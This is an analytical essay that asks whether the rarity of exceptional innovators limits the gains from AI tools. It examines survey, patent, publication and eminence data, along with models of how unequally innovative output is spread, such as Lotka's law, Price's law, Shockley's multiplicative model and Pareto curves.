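# How rare exceptional innovators are, and what that implies for the gains from new tools

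## The argument that rare innovators mean narrow gains

Innovation means bringing new products, methods or creative works into use. People differ enormously in how much they innovate, and histories of science, technology and art mostly concern a small minority. Some commentators argue that if few people innovate at a high level, a tool given to everyone will bring only narrow gains in innovation. This argument from rarity could apply to the printing press or the home computer, but the current dispute is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), because chatbots can now write software, draw pictures or explain calculus for anyone who asks.

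### The dispute

The hope that technology will turn ordinary people into innovators predates chatbots. In the early 2000s, the economist Eric von Hippel argued that innovation was "rapidly becoming democratized" (quoted in Gaddam, 2026) because computers and new means of communication let users develop products for themselves. The investor Mark Cuban talks about AI in the same terms. He told Axios in *Why Mark Cuban says AI is "the great democratizer"* (2025) that a teenager in poor circumstances now has access to the best professors and consultants and can compete with anybody.

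Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, went further in *Three Observations* (2025), writing that within a decade perhaps everyone on earth will be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person can today. By September 2026 he was announcing the revenge of the "idea guy", the would-be founder with a plan and no technical skill, whom the software industry used to laugh at. Axios reported this claim in *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026) but expressed doubt, writing that in its own experience AI had made a real difference for "a very small percentage of people", those who generate ideas or solve problems and are in a position to act on them.

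Westenberg writes more bluntly in *AI twitter's favourite lie* that most people are not tinkerers and would rather buy software than make it, however easy making it becomes. A commenter on Howes's essay *Is innovation in human nature?* quotes a broader claim from the book *Superabundance*, that most people "don't invent or innovate anything".

Cuban has also taken this side. Lake (2025), in *Mark Cuban says AI allows 'creators to become exponentially more creative'*, reports a December post in which Cuban wrote that AI "doesn't make uncreative people creative", but makes creators far more creative. That post and the remark about teenagers, made less than three months apart, seem to conflict. Whether they do depends on a detail of the argument that neither side usually states.

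### Three premises

Put in order, the sceptics' reasoning runs like this:

1. Outstanding work comes from very few people.
2. What sets those people apart is something the tool does not supply.
3. A tool raises innovation only through people who already have that something.

If all of this holds, handing the tool to everyone else adds little innovation, however much they enjoy using it.

Testing whether outstanding work comes from few people requires a standard for what counts as outstanding. An exceptional innovator is someone whose new work meets a stated high standard, such as a patent among the most cited in its field or a paper in the top one percent. If the standard is lowered to "altered a product in the past three years", a very different group of people qualifies. The passage from *Superabundance* concerns a low standard of that kind, so it may be right and still be of little use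 in estimating how many people could write a great novel or discover a drug.

The sceptics also disagree, mostly without noticing, about what most people lack. Cuban says it is creativity. Westenberg says it is partly desire and partly the ability to work out what one wants. Even with no technical barrier, a person would still have to specify the thing, judge whether the result matched, and try again when it did not. *A bespoke software revolution?*, a post signed "Jason", emphasises curiosity and willingness to take responsibility. A three-person accounting firm overwhelmed by paperwork wants the paperwork gone, and a system of its own would be one more thing to maintain. Axios mentions ideas and problem-solving, but also time and being in a position to act. The last two are circumstances, and a tool that saves time or money supplies some of them, so a sceptic who relies on circumstances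 has a weaker case than one who relies on temperament.

The optimists' best reply to this point comes from Eli Lehrer, who runs the R Street Institute, a think tank. In *AI Won't Replace Human Creativity. It Will Unleash It*, Lehrer (2026) argues that a lack of ideas has rarely limited creativity, and that the ability to carry ideas out has been scarce. The Romans understood the basics of steam power but built no useful engines. Leonardo da Vinci sketched flying machines that nobody could then build. Inventors patented a digital music player in 1979, decades before storage and batteries made one practical. If the ability to carry out ideas is what's scarce and AI supplies it, the argument from rarity fails.

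I'm not sure these cases carry that much.

The Romans and Leonardo lacked materials, and a machine that helped them draft designs would not have supplied any. Lehrer's humbler examples are different because the materials were already available. Ciabatta is less than 50 years old, but bakers had flour, water and yeast long before that, and it is hard to name anything that stopped them except that nobody had thought of it.

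People who claim that a tool works only for those who already have the missing ingredient usually argue by analogy. Jason writes that an excavator does not turn a homeowner into a contractor. Westenberg argues from history that desktop publishing became widely available in the 1980s but only a handful of people designed newsletters, and that the blogging software WordPress has made websites easy to build for over twenty years but most small businesses still pay someone else or leave a template untouched. The investor Moore, in *Most People Can't Vibe Code. Here's How We Fix That*, draws the opposite conclusion from similar precedents. Moore concedes that "vibe coding", in which a person describes software in plain words and an AI writes it, has so far reached people who were already somewhat technical. But Moore argues that Squarespace opened up website building and Canva opened up design,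 and expects easier tools to bring in millions of new makers. Neither Westenberg nor Moore counts how many people were making things before and after these tools appeared.

*It's Me, Hi. I'm the Vibe Coder* (2025), published in the newsletter Every, offers a counterexample: a person with no coding background who was spending weekend hours building an app and, during a break, came across a post declaring that vibe coding appeals only to people already keen to code. One case cannot show how common such people are, but it does expose a weakness in the sceptics' position. Jason allows that some outliers will build real systems, but says they were almost always drawn to software already. If the only evidence of that earlier interest is that they took up the tool, no newcomer could count against the claim. Testing it would require identifying the people who are interested in software before the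 tool arrives.

A teenager without money or teachers may "already" be creative and never have had a chance to show it. Such a person is a latent innovator, someone who could have innovated but did not because they lacked exposure, training, money or contacts. The economist Raj Chetty's work on "lost Einsteins" concerns people like this. So Cuban can hold both views. AI might do nothing for the uncreative and a great deal for unnoticed creative people, in which case all three premises would be true and the number of innovators would still rise. How far it rises depends on what else those people lack. Gaddam treats invention as the product of several inputs, including information, ability, mentors, capital and networks, and argues that the internet and AI have expanded only information.

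### Base rates and reference classes

Arguments about rarity rely on base rates. A base rate is how common something is in a stated population over a stated period, before anything is known about the individual case. Suppose a commuter wants to know how likely the 8:10 train is to be late tomorrow. Last year, one in ten trains across the country ran late, but three in ten of the 8:10 trains on this line did. Both base rates are correct. They differ because they come from different reference classes, which are the sets of people or past cases used to calculate the rates. The commuter should probably use the narrower class, provided it contains enough trains to give a stable rate.

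The claim that one person in a thousand innovates also has no definite meaning without a stated population, period and threshold for what counts as innovating. The figure will differ between all adults and all engineers, and between a single year and a lifetime.

Suppose three in ten trains ran late last year, and the railway then replaces its signals. Last year's rate is a poor guide to future delays if the old signals caused them, but still a good one if the cause was a shortage of drivers. A base rate records how often something happened under the conditions of the time, and a new tool changes those conditions. The rarity of exceptional innovators therefore doesn't prove by itself that a new tool will bring narrow gains. The argument also depends on the claim that the tool leaves the cause of the rarity in place.

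### Broad gains in what sense

The conclusion, like the premises, is unclear until "narrow" is defined. Its opposite, broad gains, can mean that many more people innovate, that many people become more productive, or that many people benefit from innovations made by others. Altman predicts all three in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he writes that many more people will make software and art, that one person will get much more done in 2030 than in 2020, and that faster scientific progress will bring enormous gains in quality of life. He also grants that experts will probably remain much better than novices, as long as they adopt the new tools. A sceptic could accept this and the last two predictions but still deny that many more people will innovate.

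An invention is a new idea for a product or a way of doing something. An innovation is an invention that somebody has put to use. The OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018*, the handbook that statisticians use to measure innovation, does not count an idea as an innovation until it is implemented. Productivity is how much a person or firm produces from given inputs, such as an hour of work.

The flying shuttle shows that a rare innovator can bring gains to many other people. In 1733 John Kay added two wooden boxes, a string and a handle to the loom, so that a weaver could jerk the shuttle across at speed instead of passing it from hand to hand. According to Howes, millions of weavers over some five thousand years had made no such improvement. Weavers who adopted it produced far more cloth per hour without having invented anything. Competitors pirated Kay's patent, and weavers angry about the invention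 drove him to France.

Official definitions of innovation can include adopters as well as inventors. Under the OECD definition, a business innovation must differ significantly from what that firm did before, and the firm must have put it into use or brought it to market. A workshop that installed Kay's shuttle would count as innovating. A survey that uses this definition can count many firms as innovating even if very few people in the country invent anything.

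The innovation rate is the amount of valuable new work a society produces per year, however many people produce it. It is separate from all three kinds of broad gain. To illustrate the difference, consider a hypothetical country with a million adults, 1,000 of whom each produce two inventions per year. For simplicity, every invention counts as one unit of new work. Each row below changes one thing from that starting point.

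| Change | People who invent | Inventions per year | Effect on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool doubles each inventor's output | 1,000 | 4,000 | Depends on what they invent |
| One of the year's inventions is a stove that halves every household's fuel bill | 1,000 | 2,000 | Everyone benefits |
| A tool lets the other 999,000 do their usual work a fifth faster | 1,000 | 2,000 | Nearly everyone is more productive |
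| A tool brings in 9,000 newcomers, who each invent one thing per decade | 10,000 | 2,900 | Depends on what they invent |

The first tool doubles the innovation rate, even though only one adult in a thousand innovates. One person invented the stove, but it makes everyone better off. The newcomers make inventors ten times as common, yet they raise the innovation rate by less than half as much as the first tool, which helped only existing inventors. So innovation can speed up even if few people innovate.

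Much of the public disagreement comes from skipping this step. Altman told Axios about a man who used an AI model to write software for one corner of a small industry and sold it to about 50 people, and about a computer game that perhaps only OpenAI's staff would find funny. Both are examples of entry, in which people start making a kind of thing they did not make before. They are fair evidence that software for tiny markets now pays, but they do not show whether outstanding work will become more common. Axios also reports that Americans formed over three million businesses in the first half of 2026, the most for any first half in data going back to 2005. But a new business may not offer anything new, and the boom began during the COVID pandemic, before the chatbots.

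### What would test each premise

To test whether outstanding work comes from very few people, one can count how many people innovate at a given standard and measure how unequally output is spread among them. The claim that a new tool does not supply what sets these people apart depends on why they are rare. If the cause is inborn ability, a tutor or a cheap way to build prototypes will change little, but if it is lack of money or exposure, either might change a lot.

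The claim that a tool works only through people who already have what exceptional innovation requires is partly a matter of arithmetic, since the tool's effect on total output depends on whose output it raises and by how much. The claim also depends on evidence about who has gained from new tools and whether producing more work also produces more outstanding work.

All three premises assume that a person does the innovating and the tool assists. If an AI system did exceptional work by itself, the innovation rate would no longer be limited by the number of exceptional people. Forecasters who use past base rates would then have to decide whether past innovation, all of it done by people, is still the right reference class.

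## How many people innovate

In any three-year period, about one adult in twenty makes or modifies a product for their own use. By their early thirties, about one American in 500 has applied for a patent. About one person in 46,000 is a scientist who published something every year from 1996 to 2011. Each figure is a fair measure of how many people innovate, and someone who says innovators are rare could mean any of them.

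### Household surveys

Household surveys use the loosest standard, counting anyone who says they have made or changed a product in the past three years. The share was 6 percent in the UK and 3.7 percent in Japan, with the United States (5.2 percent) and Finland (5.4 percent) in between. Tupy, a co-author of *Superabundance*, cites these figures from a book by the psychologist William von Hippel to support the book's claim that most people invent nothing. But the economist Eric von Hippel, who did the surveys and wrote that innovation was becoming democratized, treats them as evidence that consumers are an overlooked source of new products. Six percent of British adults is about three million people, so it isn't obvious which reading is right.

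Eric von Hippel and his colleagues discarded yes answers that described things people had made for their jobs or home-made copies of products already on sale. Someone who adapted a wheelchair to cope with gravel would probably count, but someone who built a bookshelf from a plan would not, and neither would a nurse who redesigned a drip stand for the ward. The 6 percent therefore leaves out whatever people invent at work.

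Tupy's conclusion also doesn't follow from the numbers, because they cover only three years. Adulthood lasts about 60 years, or 20 such periods. If the same 6 percent of people innovate in every period, the other 94 percent never do, and Tupy is right. If each period's 6 percent were instead a random draw, 71 percent of people would innovate at least once (1 − 0.94²⁰ = 0.71). The true share is presumably between 6 and 71 percent, since a person with a workshop and a habit of fixing things is likely to innovate again. To estimate it, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly, or ask people about their whole lives and rely on their memories.

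A survey about products also misses new ways of organising people. Someone who needs sunscreen on their back usually asks a friend instead of building a device, and Tupy argues that human evolution favoured such social solutions, including the division of labour. A product survey would record a modified garden tool but not a better way to share out night shifts in a hospital, which may be worth more.

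### Patents

Applying for a patent is a higher standard, since the applicant has to claim that the idea is new to the world. The best count comes from *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017), which linked US patent records to tax records. It defines an inventor as anyone named as one on a patent application from 2001 to 2012 or on a patent granted from 1996 to 2014. An engineer at a large company counts, even though the company usually owns the patent.

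Their main sample is 16.4 million US citizens, born from 1980 to 1984, whose parents they could identify. Of these, 34,973 were inventors, or 2.1 per 1,000. The researchers could not match about 12 percent of inventors to a tax record, often because of a common name such as John Smith, so the true rate is slightly higher, but at most 2.4 per 1,000.

Age matters much more, because the people in the sample were only 28 to 32 in 2012, and most inventors patent later than that. *The Lifecycle of Inventors* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2016), an earlier draft of the same study, attributes only 13 percent of patents to people aged 32 or under. Among people who applied in 2000 for patents they later received, the most common age was 38, according to *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019). *Invention and the Life Course*, which covers about 1.2 million US inventors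 from 1976 to 2017, puts the peak in the early 40s for both women and men. The average age of inventors also rose from 43 in 2000 to 46 in 2016, according to *Measuring the Characteristics and Employment Dynamics of U.S. Inventors* (Akcigit and Goldschlag, 2025).

An older group that Bell and colleagues followed up to age 40, born in 1971 and 1972, gives a rough estimate of how many people patent over a lifetime. They studied this group to check that children of richer parents still patented more, and they chart the rates by parental income without giving an overall one. The group contained about 11,000 people, of whom 131 were inventors, or 12 per 1,000. That rate is probably too high, because the group comes from a stratified sample of tax returns, which draws more heavily on some kinds of taxpayer than on others, and such samples usually include extra high-income families.

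Two rough calculations give an upper and a lower limit for the share of people who ever patent. If people aged 32 or under produce 13 percent of patents, and nobody patented both before and after that age, the lifetime rate would be about 16 per 1,000 (2.1 ÷ 0.13). Many inventors do patent again, so the real figure must be lower. The lower limit is about 5 per 1,000, because the full dataset contains 1.2 million inventors in a country of roughly 230 million adults, and it covers less than two decades, or about half a working life. A lifetime rate of around 1 percent would fit both limits, and is several times the 2 per 1,000 that people usually quote from this research.

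The rate also varies widely between groups. At the ten colleges whose graduates receive the most patents, Bell and colleagues found that 5.6 percent of students had a patent by age 30, about 28 times the national average. Among roughly 430,000 former pupils of New York City's public schools, most of them from low-income families, the rate by about the same age was 1 per 1,000. Even the national sample doesn't fully represent the country's inventors, because it leaves out most people who moved to the United States as adults. Akcigit and Goldschlag found that immigrants' share of US inventors rose from about 24 percent in 2000 to almost 35 percent in 2016.

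Most patents are not outstanding work. The median inventor in the full dataset had one application and one citation from a later patent. Bell and colleagues call inventors highly cited if their citations put them in the top 5 percent of inventors born in the same year. In the group born from 1980 to 1984, about 1,750 people, or one in 9,400, meet this standard.

That figure is weak evidence of how rare great inventors are, because it mostly follows from the definition. The top 5 percent of inventors will always be 5 percent of inventors, however good their work is. The group's young age is an even bigger problem here than for patents in general, since the median inventor in it had no citations by 2014. Bell and colleagues found that inventors tend to do their most cited work around age 40 or later, so many who will eventually stand out in this generation had not yet done so.

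Patent records also leave out people whose innovations can't be patented, such as novelists. Akcigit and Goldschlag warn that many innovations have no patent, that many patents have little value, and that companies often launch new products without patenting anything. In their matched data, the average patent names 2.8 inventors, and a head count includes each of them as a full inventor, even any who contributed little. The number of people who had the central idea is probably smaller than the number named.

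### Scientists who publish every year

Scientific papers name their authors and cite the earlier papers they use, which makes it easier to connect people with outstanding work. *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014) counted 15,153,100 people with at least one publication from 1996 to 2011 in Scopus, a large database made up mainly of journal articles. Only 150,608 of them, or 1 percent, published in all 16 years.

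Members of this continuously publishing core wrote or co-wrote 41.7 percent of the period's 25.8 million papers. Only 3,190 papers, about one in 8,000, received more than 1,000 citations, and members of the core wrote or co-wrote 2,778 of them, or 87.1 percent.

A paper counts towards the core's share if even one of its authors belongs to the core, so these figures don't mean that 1 percent of scientists did 87 percent of the best science. Ioannidis and colleagues report an average of 122.7 papers for each core member and 4.9 for everyone else, which means the core held about 20 percent of all author places on papers. That is a lot for 1 percent of authors, but it is about half the core's 41.7 percent share of papers. The remaining places on those papers went to students, collaborators and occasional authors.

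Large teams also inflate the 87.1 percent figure. If core members held a fifth of author places, distributed at random, 87 percent of papers with nine authors would include at least one core member (1 − 0.8⁹ = 0.87). Many highly cited papers have nine or more authors.

Team size can't explain everything, though. Ioannidis and colleagues found that 38.1 percent of the core averaged at least 20 citations per paper, compared with 10.2 percent of authors outside it. Among people with more than 50 papers, core members tended to have more citations than others with the same number of papers. The gap narrowed for people with more than 350 papers, and core members with fewer than 50 were cited no more than authors who had gone a single year without publishing.

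Publishing every year is mainly a test of persistence and timing. Scientists who started in 1998, retired in 2009, or took a single year off all fail it. About 73,000 people missed exactly one year. When Ioannidis and colleagues required only one publication every two years, the core tripled to 465,181.

It also leaves out many successful scientists. A common measure of success is the h-index, which is 16 for someone who has 16 papers with at least 16 citations each. By one rule of thumb, a successful scientist has an h-index of 16 after 16 years. In the core, 110,402 people reached that level, but so did 144,435 people outside it. More than half of the scientists who were successful by this measure had therefore missed at least one year.

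But most of the core never wrote a paper with more than 1,000 citations. If half of them had, those 2,778 papers would average at least 27 core members each, even if nobody appeared on more than one. Few fields outside particle physics have author lists that long. People who wrote the most cited papers are probably much rarer than one author in a hundred.

The denominator needs the same care, because 58.2 percent of the 15 million authors published in only one year. Many of them were presumably students who left research, or doctors who wrote up a single case. Scopus also sometimes gives one person two identities or merges two people into one, but this is a smaller problem. Ioannidis and colleagues checked 20 core authors by hand and found that each was a single person who had published every year. They also checked 20 authors outside the core and could not rule out errors for five, who had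 very common names, but they concluded that the total of about 15 million was roughly right.

### Lists of eminent people

Historians and psychologists have long used an even stricter standard, counting only people whom later generations remember. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), the statistician Francis Galton used a biographical handbook of notable contemporaries and obituaries in *The Times* to estimate that about 250 in every million men, or one in 4,000, were eminent. His count included judges, statesmen and military commanders, so many of these men had not innovated in any ordinary sense.

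Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment* (2003) covers the arts and sciences from 800 BC to 1950. Murray counted people as significant if at least half of the relevant encyclopedias and specialist histories mentioned them, and found 4,002. Tens of billions of people lived during those centuries, so the rate is far below one in a million.

Both lists depend on what earlier editors chose to print. Some craftsmen surely improved their tools without leaving a name, and no encyclopedia can include them. Reference books also have limited space. If twice as many people had composed great symphonies, a one-volume history of music would not be twice as long, so each composer would have been less likely to appear in it. Such lists can show whom later writers considered most important, but they are a poor measure of how many people did important work or were capable of it.

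### Why the answers are so far apart

Converting these counts to a common scale shows how much the choice of definition matters.

| Who counts | Out of whom | Period | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made or modified a product | UK adults | Three years | 6,000 |
| Made or modified a product | Japanese adults | Three years | 3,700 |
| Applied for or received a patent | US citizens born 1980–84 | Up to their early thirties | 213 |
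| Highly cited inventor | US citizens born 1980–84 | Up to their early thirties | 11 |
| Published every year | Authors of scientific papers | 1996–2011 | 994 |
| Published every year | Everyone alive in 2011 | 1996–2011 | 2 |
| Eminent, according to Galton | Men in Victorian Britain | A lifetime | 25 |
| Significant, according to Murray | Everyone who lived from 800 BC to 1950 | 2,750 years | Less than 0.1 |

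The highest rate is more than 60,000 times the lowest. Most of that gap comes from the standard for counting someone as an innovator, but the population used for comparison matters almost as much. The same 150,608 scientists are 994 in every 100,000 authors and 2 in every 100,000 people alive, so the first rate is more than 450 times the second.

Comparing figures that cover different periods can exaggerate or understate a difference. In these figures, British adults make or modify products about 28 times as often as young Americans patent, and the gap would be wider over equal periods. The survey covers three years, while the patent figure covers everything people had done by their early thirties.

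Exceptional scientists look rare as a share of the world's population, which includes infants and people who never went to school, but fairly common as a share of people with doctorates. A sceptic can therefore choose the rate that suits their argument without saying anything false. The appropriate denominator depends on who will receive the tool. For a chatbot that anyone can use, it is everyone with access, almost none of whom do research. For software that only laboratories buy, it is the people who work in laboratories.

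### Where the first premise holds

The first premise of the argument from rarity is that outstanding work comes from very few people. If household innovations count, the evidence does not show that innovators are few, because a rate of 6 percent of people in three years could add up to a small minority or a large majority over a lifetime. But household innovations are rarely outstanding. Patent holders are a small minority, probably about 1 percent of Americans over a lifetime, but most of their patents are not outstanding either. The premise is convincing only for high standards, such as a paper with more than 1,000 citations or an invention that others build on for decades.

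The number of exceptional innovators depends on whether the standard is relative or absolute. A relative standard sets a rank, such as the top 5 percent of inventors by citations. An absolute standard sets a level of achievement, such as curing a disease that nobody could cure before. If a new tool made every inventor's work twice as good, the top 5 percent would still be 5 percent, but the number who met an absolute standard could rise. Encyclopedias and prize committees mostly use relative standards, partly because they have a fixed number of pages or prizes, so counts based on their selections would make exceptional innovators look rare under almost any circumstances.

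More papers can reach a fixed threshold of 1,000 citations if scientists write more papers and cite each other more often. That happened during the period that Ioannidis and colleagues studied, when annual publications in the database rose from 1.1 million to 2.4 million. A growing number of highly cited papers would therefore not prove that science was producing more important discoveries.

The number of innovators can also grow even when the rate is low. Ioannidis and colleagues estimated how many scientists began a 16-year run of publishing every year, projecting the later years from the rate at which earlier scientists had dropped out. Their estimate rises from 16,877 for runs that began in 1997 to 26,562 for those that began in 2003, an increase of 57 percent in six years. Over longer periods, population growth has a similar effect. Tupy points out that about 300 million people were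 alive in the time of Caesar Augustus, compared with 7.8 billion when the essay appeared. If one person in a million had the potential to be a great inventor in both periods, there were 300 such people in the Roman era and 7,800 in the modern one.

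## How unequally innovative output is spread

Even if inventors were common, a small group of them could produce most of a country's inventions. A head count wouldn't show this, because it counts a person with one patent the same as a person with a hundred. In the data of Bell and colleagues, the median US inventor had one patent application, but the standard deviation, which measures how far people typically are from the average, was 11.1. Nobody can have fewer than zero applications, so nearly all of that spread must come from people far above the median. For example, a group in which 99 inventors had one application each and the hundredth had 113 would have about the same standard deviation.

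Gaps in innovative output are far wider than the margins in most contests. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2016 Olympics in 9.81 seconds, and the runner-up took 9.89. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of the textbook *The Science of Science*, contrasts such results with the career of the mathematician Paul Erdős, who wrote or co-wrote 1,475 papers. That is about two a month for 60 years, while a typical scientist in 2015 wrote or co-wrote about two and a half a year.

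Papers, patents and citations follow heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few very large values make up much of the total. Adult heights, by contrast, roughly follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, in which most people are close to the average and nobody is ten times as tall as anybody else. The share of output that comes from the largest values depends on the exact shape of the heavy-tailed distribution, which researchers have debated for a century.

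### Lotka's law and Price's law

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka looked for a pattern in how many papers chemists publish. According to Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, Lotka used 6,891 authors listed in the index *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916 and credited each paper only to its senior author. The number of authors with a given number of papers was roughly proportional to one divided by the square of that number. Under this pattern, for every 100 authors with one paper, 25 have two (100 ÷ 2²), about 11 have three (100 ÷ 3²) and one has ten (100 ÷ 10²).

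Statisticians call this kind of curve a power law, because the number of authors depends on the number of papers raised to a fixed power. Black (2004) notes in *Lotka's law* that the power is often nearly 2, and Lotka's estimate for the chemists was 1.888.

Output is more unequal than the ratio of one author with ten papers for every 100 with a single paper may suggest, because some authors write far more than ten. The most prolific chemist had 346 papers. If the inverse-square law held exactly up to that point, 61 percent of the chemists would have written one paper each, and together they would account for only 16 percent of all papers. The 6 percent with ten or more would account for 56 percent.

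In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a more extreme rule, that the number of people who write half the papers in a field is the square root of its total number of authors. In a field of 100 authors, ten people would write half the papers, and in a field of a million, 1,000 would. If Price were right, the share of people who write half the papers would fall from 10 percent to 0.1 percent as a field grew from 100 authors to a million, and most of the additional scientists would contribute little.

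Later data contradict Price's law, which holds that the square root of the number of researchers produces half the output. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, counted the articles that 490,185 researchers published in the leading journals of 54 fields between 2000 and mid-2009. Under Price's law, about 700 of them, or 0.14 percent, would have produced half the articles. In fact, the top 1 percent, about 4,900 people, produced 10 percent.

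The law also fails within single fields, where Price meant it to apply. The agriculture sample had 25,006 researchers, who averaged 1.91 articles each. The top 158 (the square root of 25,006) would have needed about 150 articles each to account for half of the total. Only 460 people had at least ten, and the standard deviation was 2.54, far too low for 158 people to have written close to 150 each.

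Price's law follows from Lotka's only if the inverse-square pattern continues almost without limit. For that to hold, the most prolific of Lotka's chemists would have had to write about 4,000 papers in ten years, or more than one a day. The actual maximum was 346. With that maximum, Lotka's law implies that about 300 of the chemists wrote half the papers, whereas Price's law gives 83.

### How small advantages multiply

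The physicist William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the transistor, wanted to know why colleagues differed so much in how many papers they published. Shockley gathered records from several laboratories, including Los Alamos and Brookhaven, and published an explanation in 1957. To publish a paper, a scientist has to get through a series of steps:

1. Find a good problem.
2. Make progress on it.
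3. Recognise a worthwhile result.
4. Decide when to stop and write it up.
5. Write adequately.
6. Learn from criticism.
7. Submit the paper to a journal.
8. Make whatever changes the journal requires.

A scientist who fails at any step produces no paper. If the chance of getting through each step is independent of the others, the scientist's rate of publication is proportional to the product of the eight chances.

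If a scientist's output is the product of eight skills, someone 20 percent better than average at each skill publishes 4.3 times as many papers as an average colleague (1.2⁸ = 4.3). Someone 20 percent worse at each publishes 0.17 times as many (0.8⁸ = 0.17), so the gap between the two is nearly 26 to 1. If output depended on the average of the skills instead, the better scientist would publish only 50 percent more than the worse one.

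Shockley's model can also explain why exceptional researchers are rare even if no one has an extraordinary gift. A commenter on the blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers* calculated that if half of all researchers are above average at each step, and the steps are independent, only about four in 1,000 are above average at all eight.

The multiplication leads to a particular curve. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution. So the logarithm of output should be roughly normal, and statisticians call output itself lognormal. The probability that a person produces N papers is then

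P(N) = exp(−(ln N − μ)² / 2σ²) / (Nσ√(2π)),

where μ is the average of ln N and σ is its standard deviation. If σ is 1, each standard deviation above the middle multiplies output by 2.7 instead of adding a fixed amount. A person two standard deviations up produces 7.4 times as much as the median person, and a person three up produces 20 times as much. Eight independent steps would give a σ of 1 if, on each step, people typically differed by about 40 percent.

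The lognormal curve fits well over a wide range. *The Science of Science* shows it fitted to the publication counts of more than three million authors from 1969 to 2004, all of whom had published something. But Zener (1968), who extended Shockley's model, describes typical laboratory data in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years. A lognormal curve cannot include these people, since zero has no logarithm. The hurdle model accounts for them better, because a person with no chance of clearing one step produces nothing.

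The assumption of independence is more doubtful. Someone who writes clearly may also respond well to criticism, and if skills go together, the gaps in output are wider than the model predicts. Collaboration narrows them. Commenters on the blog post note that a scientist who writes badly can team up with someone who writes well, so a single weakness need not ruin their output.

Shockley also noticed that pay varied less than output. The best-paid researchers earned perhaps 50 to 100 percent more than their peers, while the most productive published many times as much. An employer who wanted the most papers per dollar would therefore hire a few highly productive researchers and pay them far above the usual scale.

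### The share held by the top

The other common candidate is the Pareto distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who found that about 20 percent of people owned about 80 percent of the land. In a Pareto distribution, the proportion of people who produce more than x is (m/x)ᵃ, where m is the lowest output and a determines how quickly the proportion falls as x rises. Doubling x leaves a quarter as many people above it if a is 2, and about 35 percent as many if a is 1.5.

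This gives a simple formula for how much the top people produce. To be in the top fraction p, a person must produce at least m × p^(−1/a). The average output of everyone above a threshold is always the same multiple of that threshold, a/(a − 1), as long as a is greater than 1. So people in the top fraction produce p^(−1/a) times the overall average. Since they make up a fraction p of the population, their share of the total is p × p^(−1/a), or

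p^(1 − 1/a).

If output follows a Pareto distribution with exponent a = 2, the top 1 percent of innovators produce 0.01^(1/2), or 10 percent, of the total. If a = 1.5, they produce 0.01^(1/3), or 21.5 percent. Output is as unequal within the top 1 percent as it is overall. When a = 2, the top 1 percent of that group produce 10 percent of its output.

| Distribution | Share of top 20% | Share of top 5% | Share of top 1% |
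|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 | 24% | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 56% | 26% | 9% |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 45% | 22% | 10% |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 58% | 37% | 21.5% |
| Pareto, a = 1.16 (Pareto's 80:20) | 80% | 66% | 53% |
| Researchers counted by O'Boyle and Aguinis | – | 26% | 10% |

The researchers' output is clearly not normally distributed. It fits the lognormal curve about as well as the Pareto curve with a = 2, so we cannot tell from the shares alone which of the two is right. Output is also far less concentrated than it would be under the 80:20 rule that people often apply to talent. If that rule held with a Pareto tail, the top 1 percent would produce more than half of the total.

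Lotka's exponent of 2 corresponds to a = 1, because Lotka's law concerns authors with exactly n papers, while the Pareto formula concerns people who produce more than x. The formula breaks down at a = 1 because total output would be infinite. An exact inverse-square law therefore can't continue indefinitely, and the most prolific authors must be rarer than it predicts.

### The dispute over star performers

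O'Boyle and Aguinis wanted to overturn the assumption in management research that workers' performance follows a normal curve. They studied researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, with 198 samples and 633,263 people in all. They fitted a normal curve and a Pareto curve to each sample, and the Pareto curve fit better in 186 of the 198.

The normal curve badly underestimates the number of top performers. In agriculture, it predicts that about 35 researchers would have ten or more articles, but 460 did. Among 3,313 people nominated for Grammy awards, it predicts that five would have more than ten nominations, but 64 did. The pattern was weakest for politicians, for whom the Pareto curve fit better than the normal curve in only 31 of 42 samples.

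But O'Boyle and Aguinis compared only two curves, the normal and the Pareto, and a normal curve fits counts of articles poorly. With the average and spread found in agriculture, it implies that more than a fifth of researchers published a negative number of articles. The Pareto curve's better fit shows that output is skewed, but not that the Pareto curve is correct.

They also concluded that most performance comes from a small elite, which overstates their results for researchers. The top 5 percent of researchers produced 26 percent of the articles, less than the 46 percent produced by the middle 68 percent (the 16th to the 84th percentile).

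In *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2013) replied that the extreme skew might come from the measures rather than the people. They set out seven conditions a measure must meet before it can be used to infer how job performance is distributed. Among other things, it has to reflect what workers do and combine several kinds of behaviour. Award nominations and articles in top journals record only successes.

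A moderate difference in skill can produce a large difference in award nominations. Suppose the quality of two film editors' work varies from job to job along normal curves with the same standard deviation, and one editor's average is one standard deviation higher. If a nomination requires work three standard deviations above the weaker editor's average, the weaker editor reaches that level in about 1.3 jobs per 1,000 and the stronger one in about 23, or roughly 17 times as often.

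Marritt writes in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think* that the key demonstration by Beck and colleagues was that sampling only the upper tail of a normal curve can also mislead. On a normal curve, about 2.3 percent of people are more than two standard deviations above average. Nearly three quarters of that group are less than two and a half standard deviations above average, and only about 6 percent are more than three. A researcher who sampled only this group would find most people near the bottom and a long thin tail above them, much like the pattern in O'Boyle and Aguinis's samples. Those samples included only researchers with at least one article in a leading journal and entertainers with at least one nomination or similar honour.

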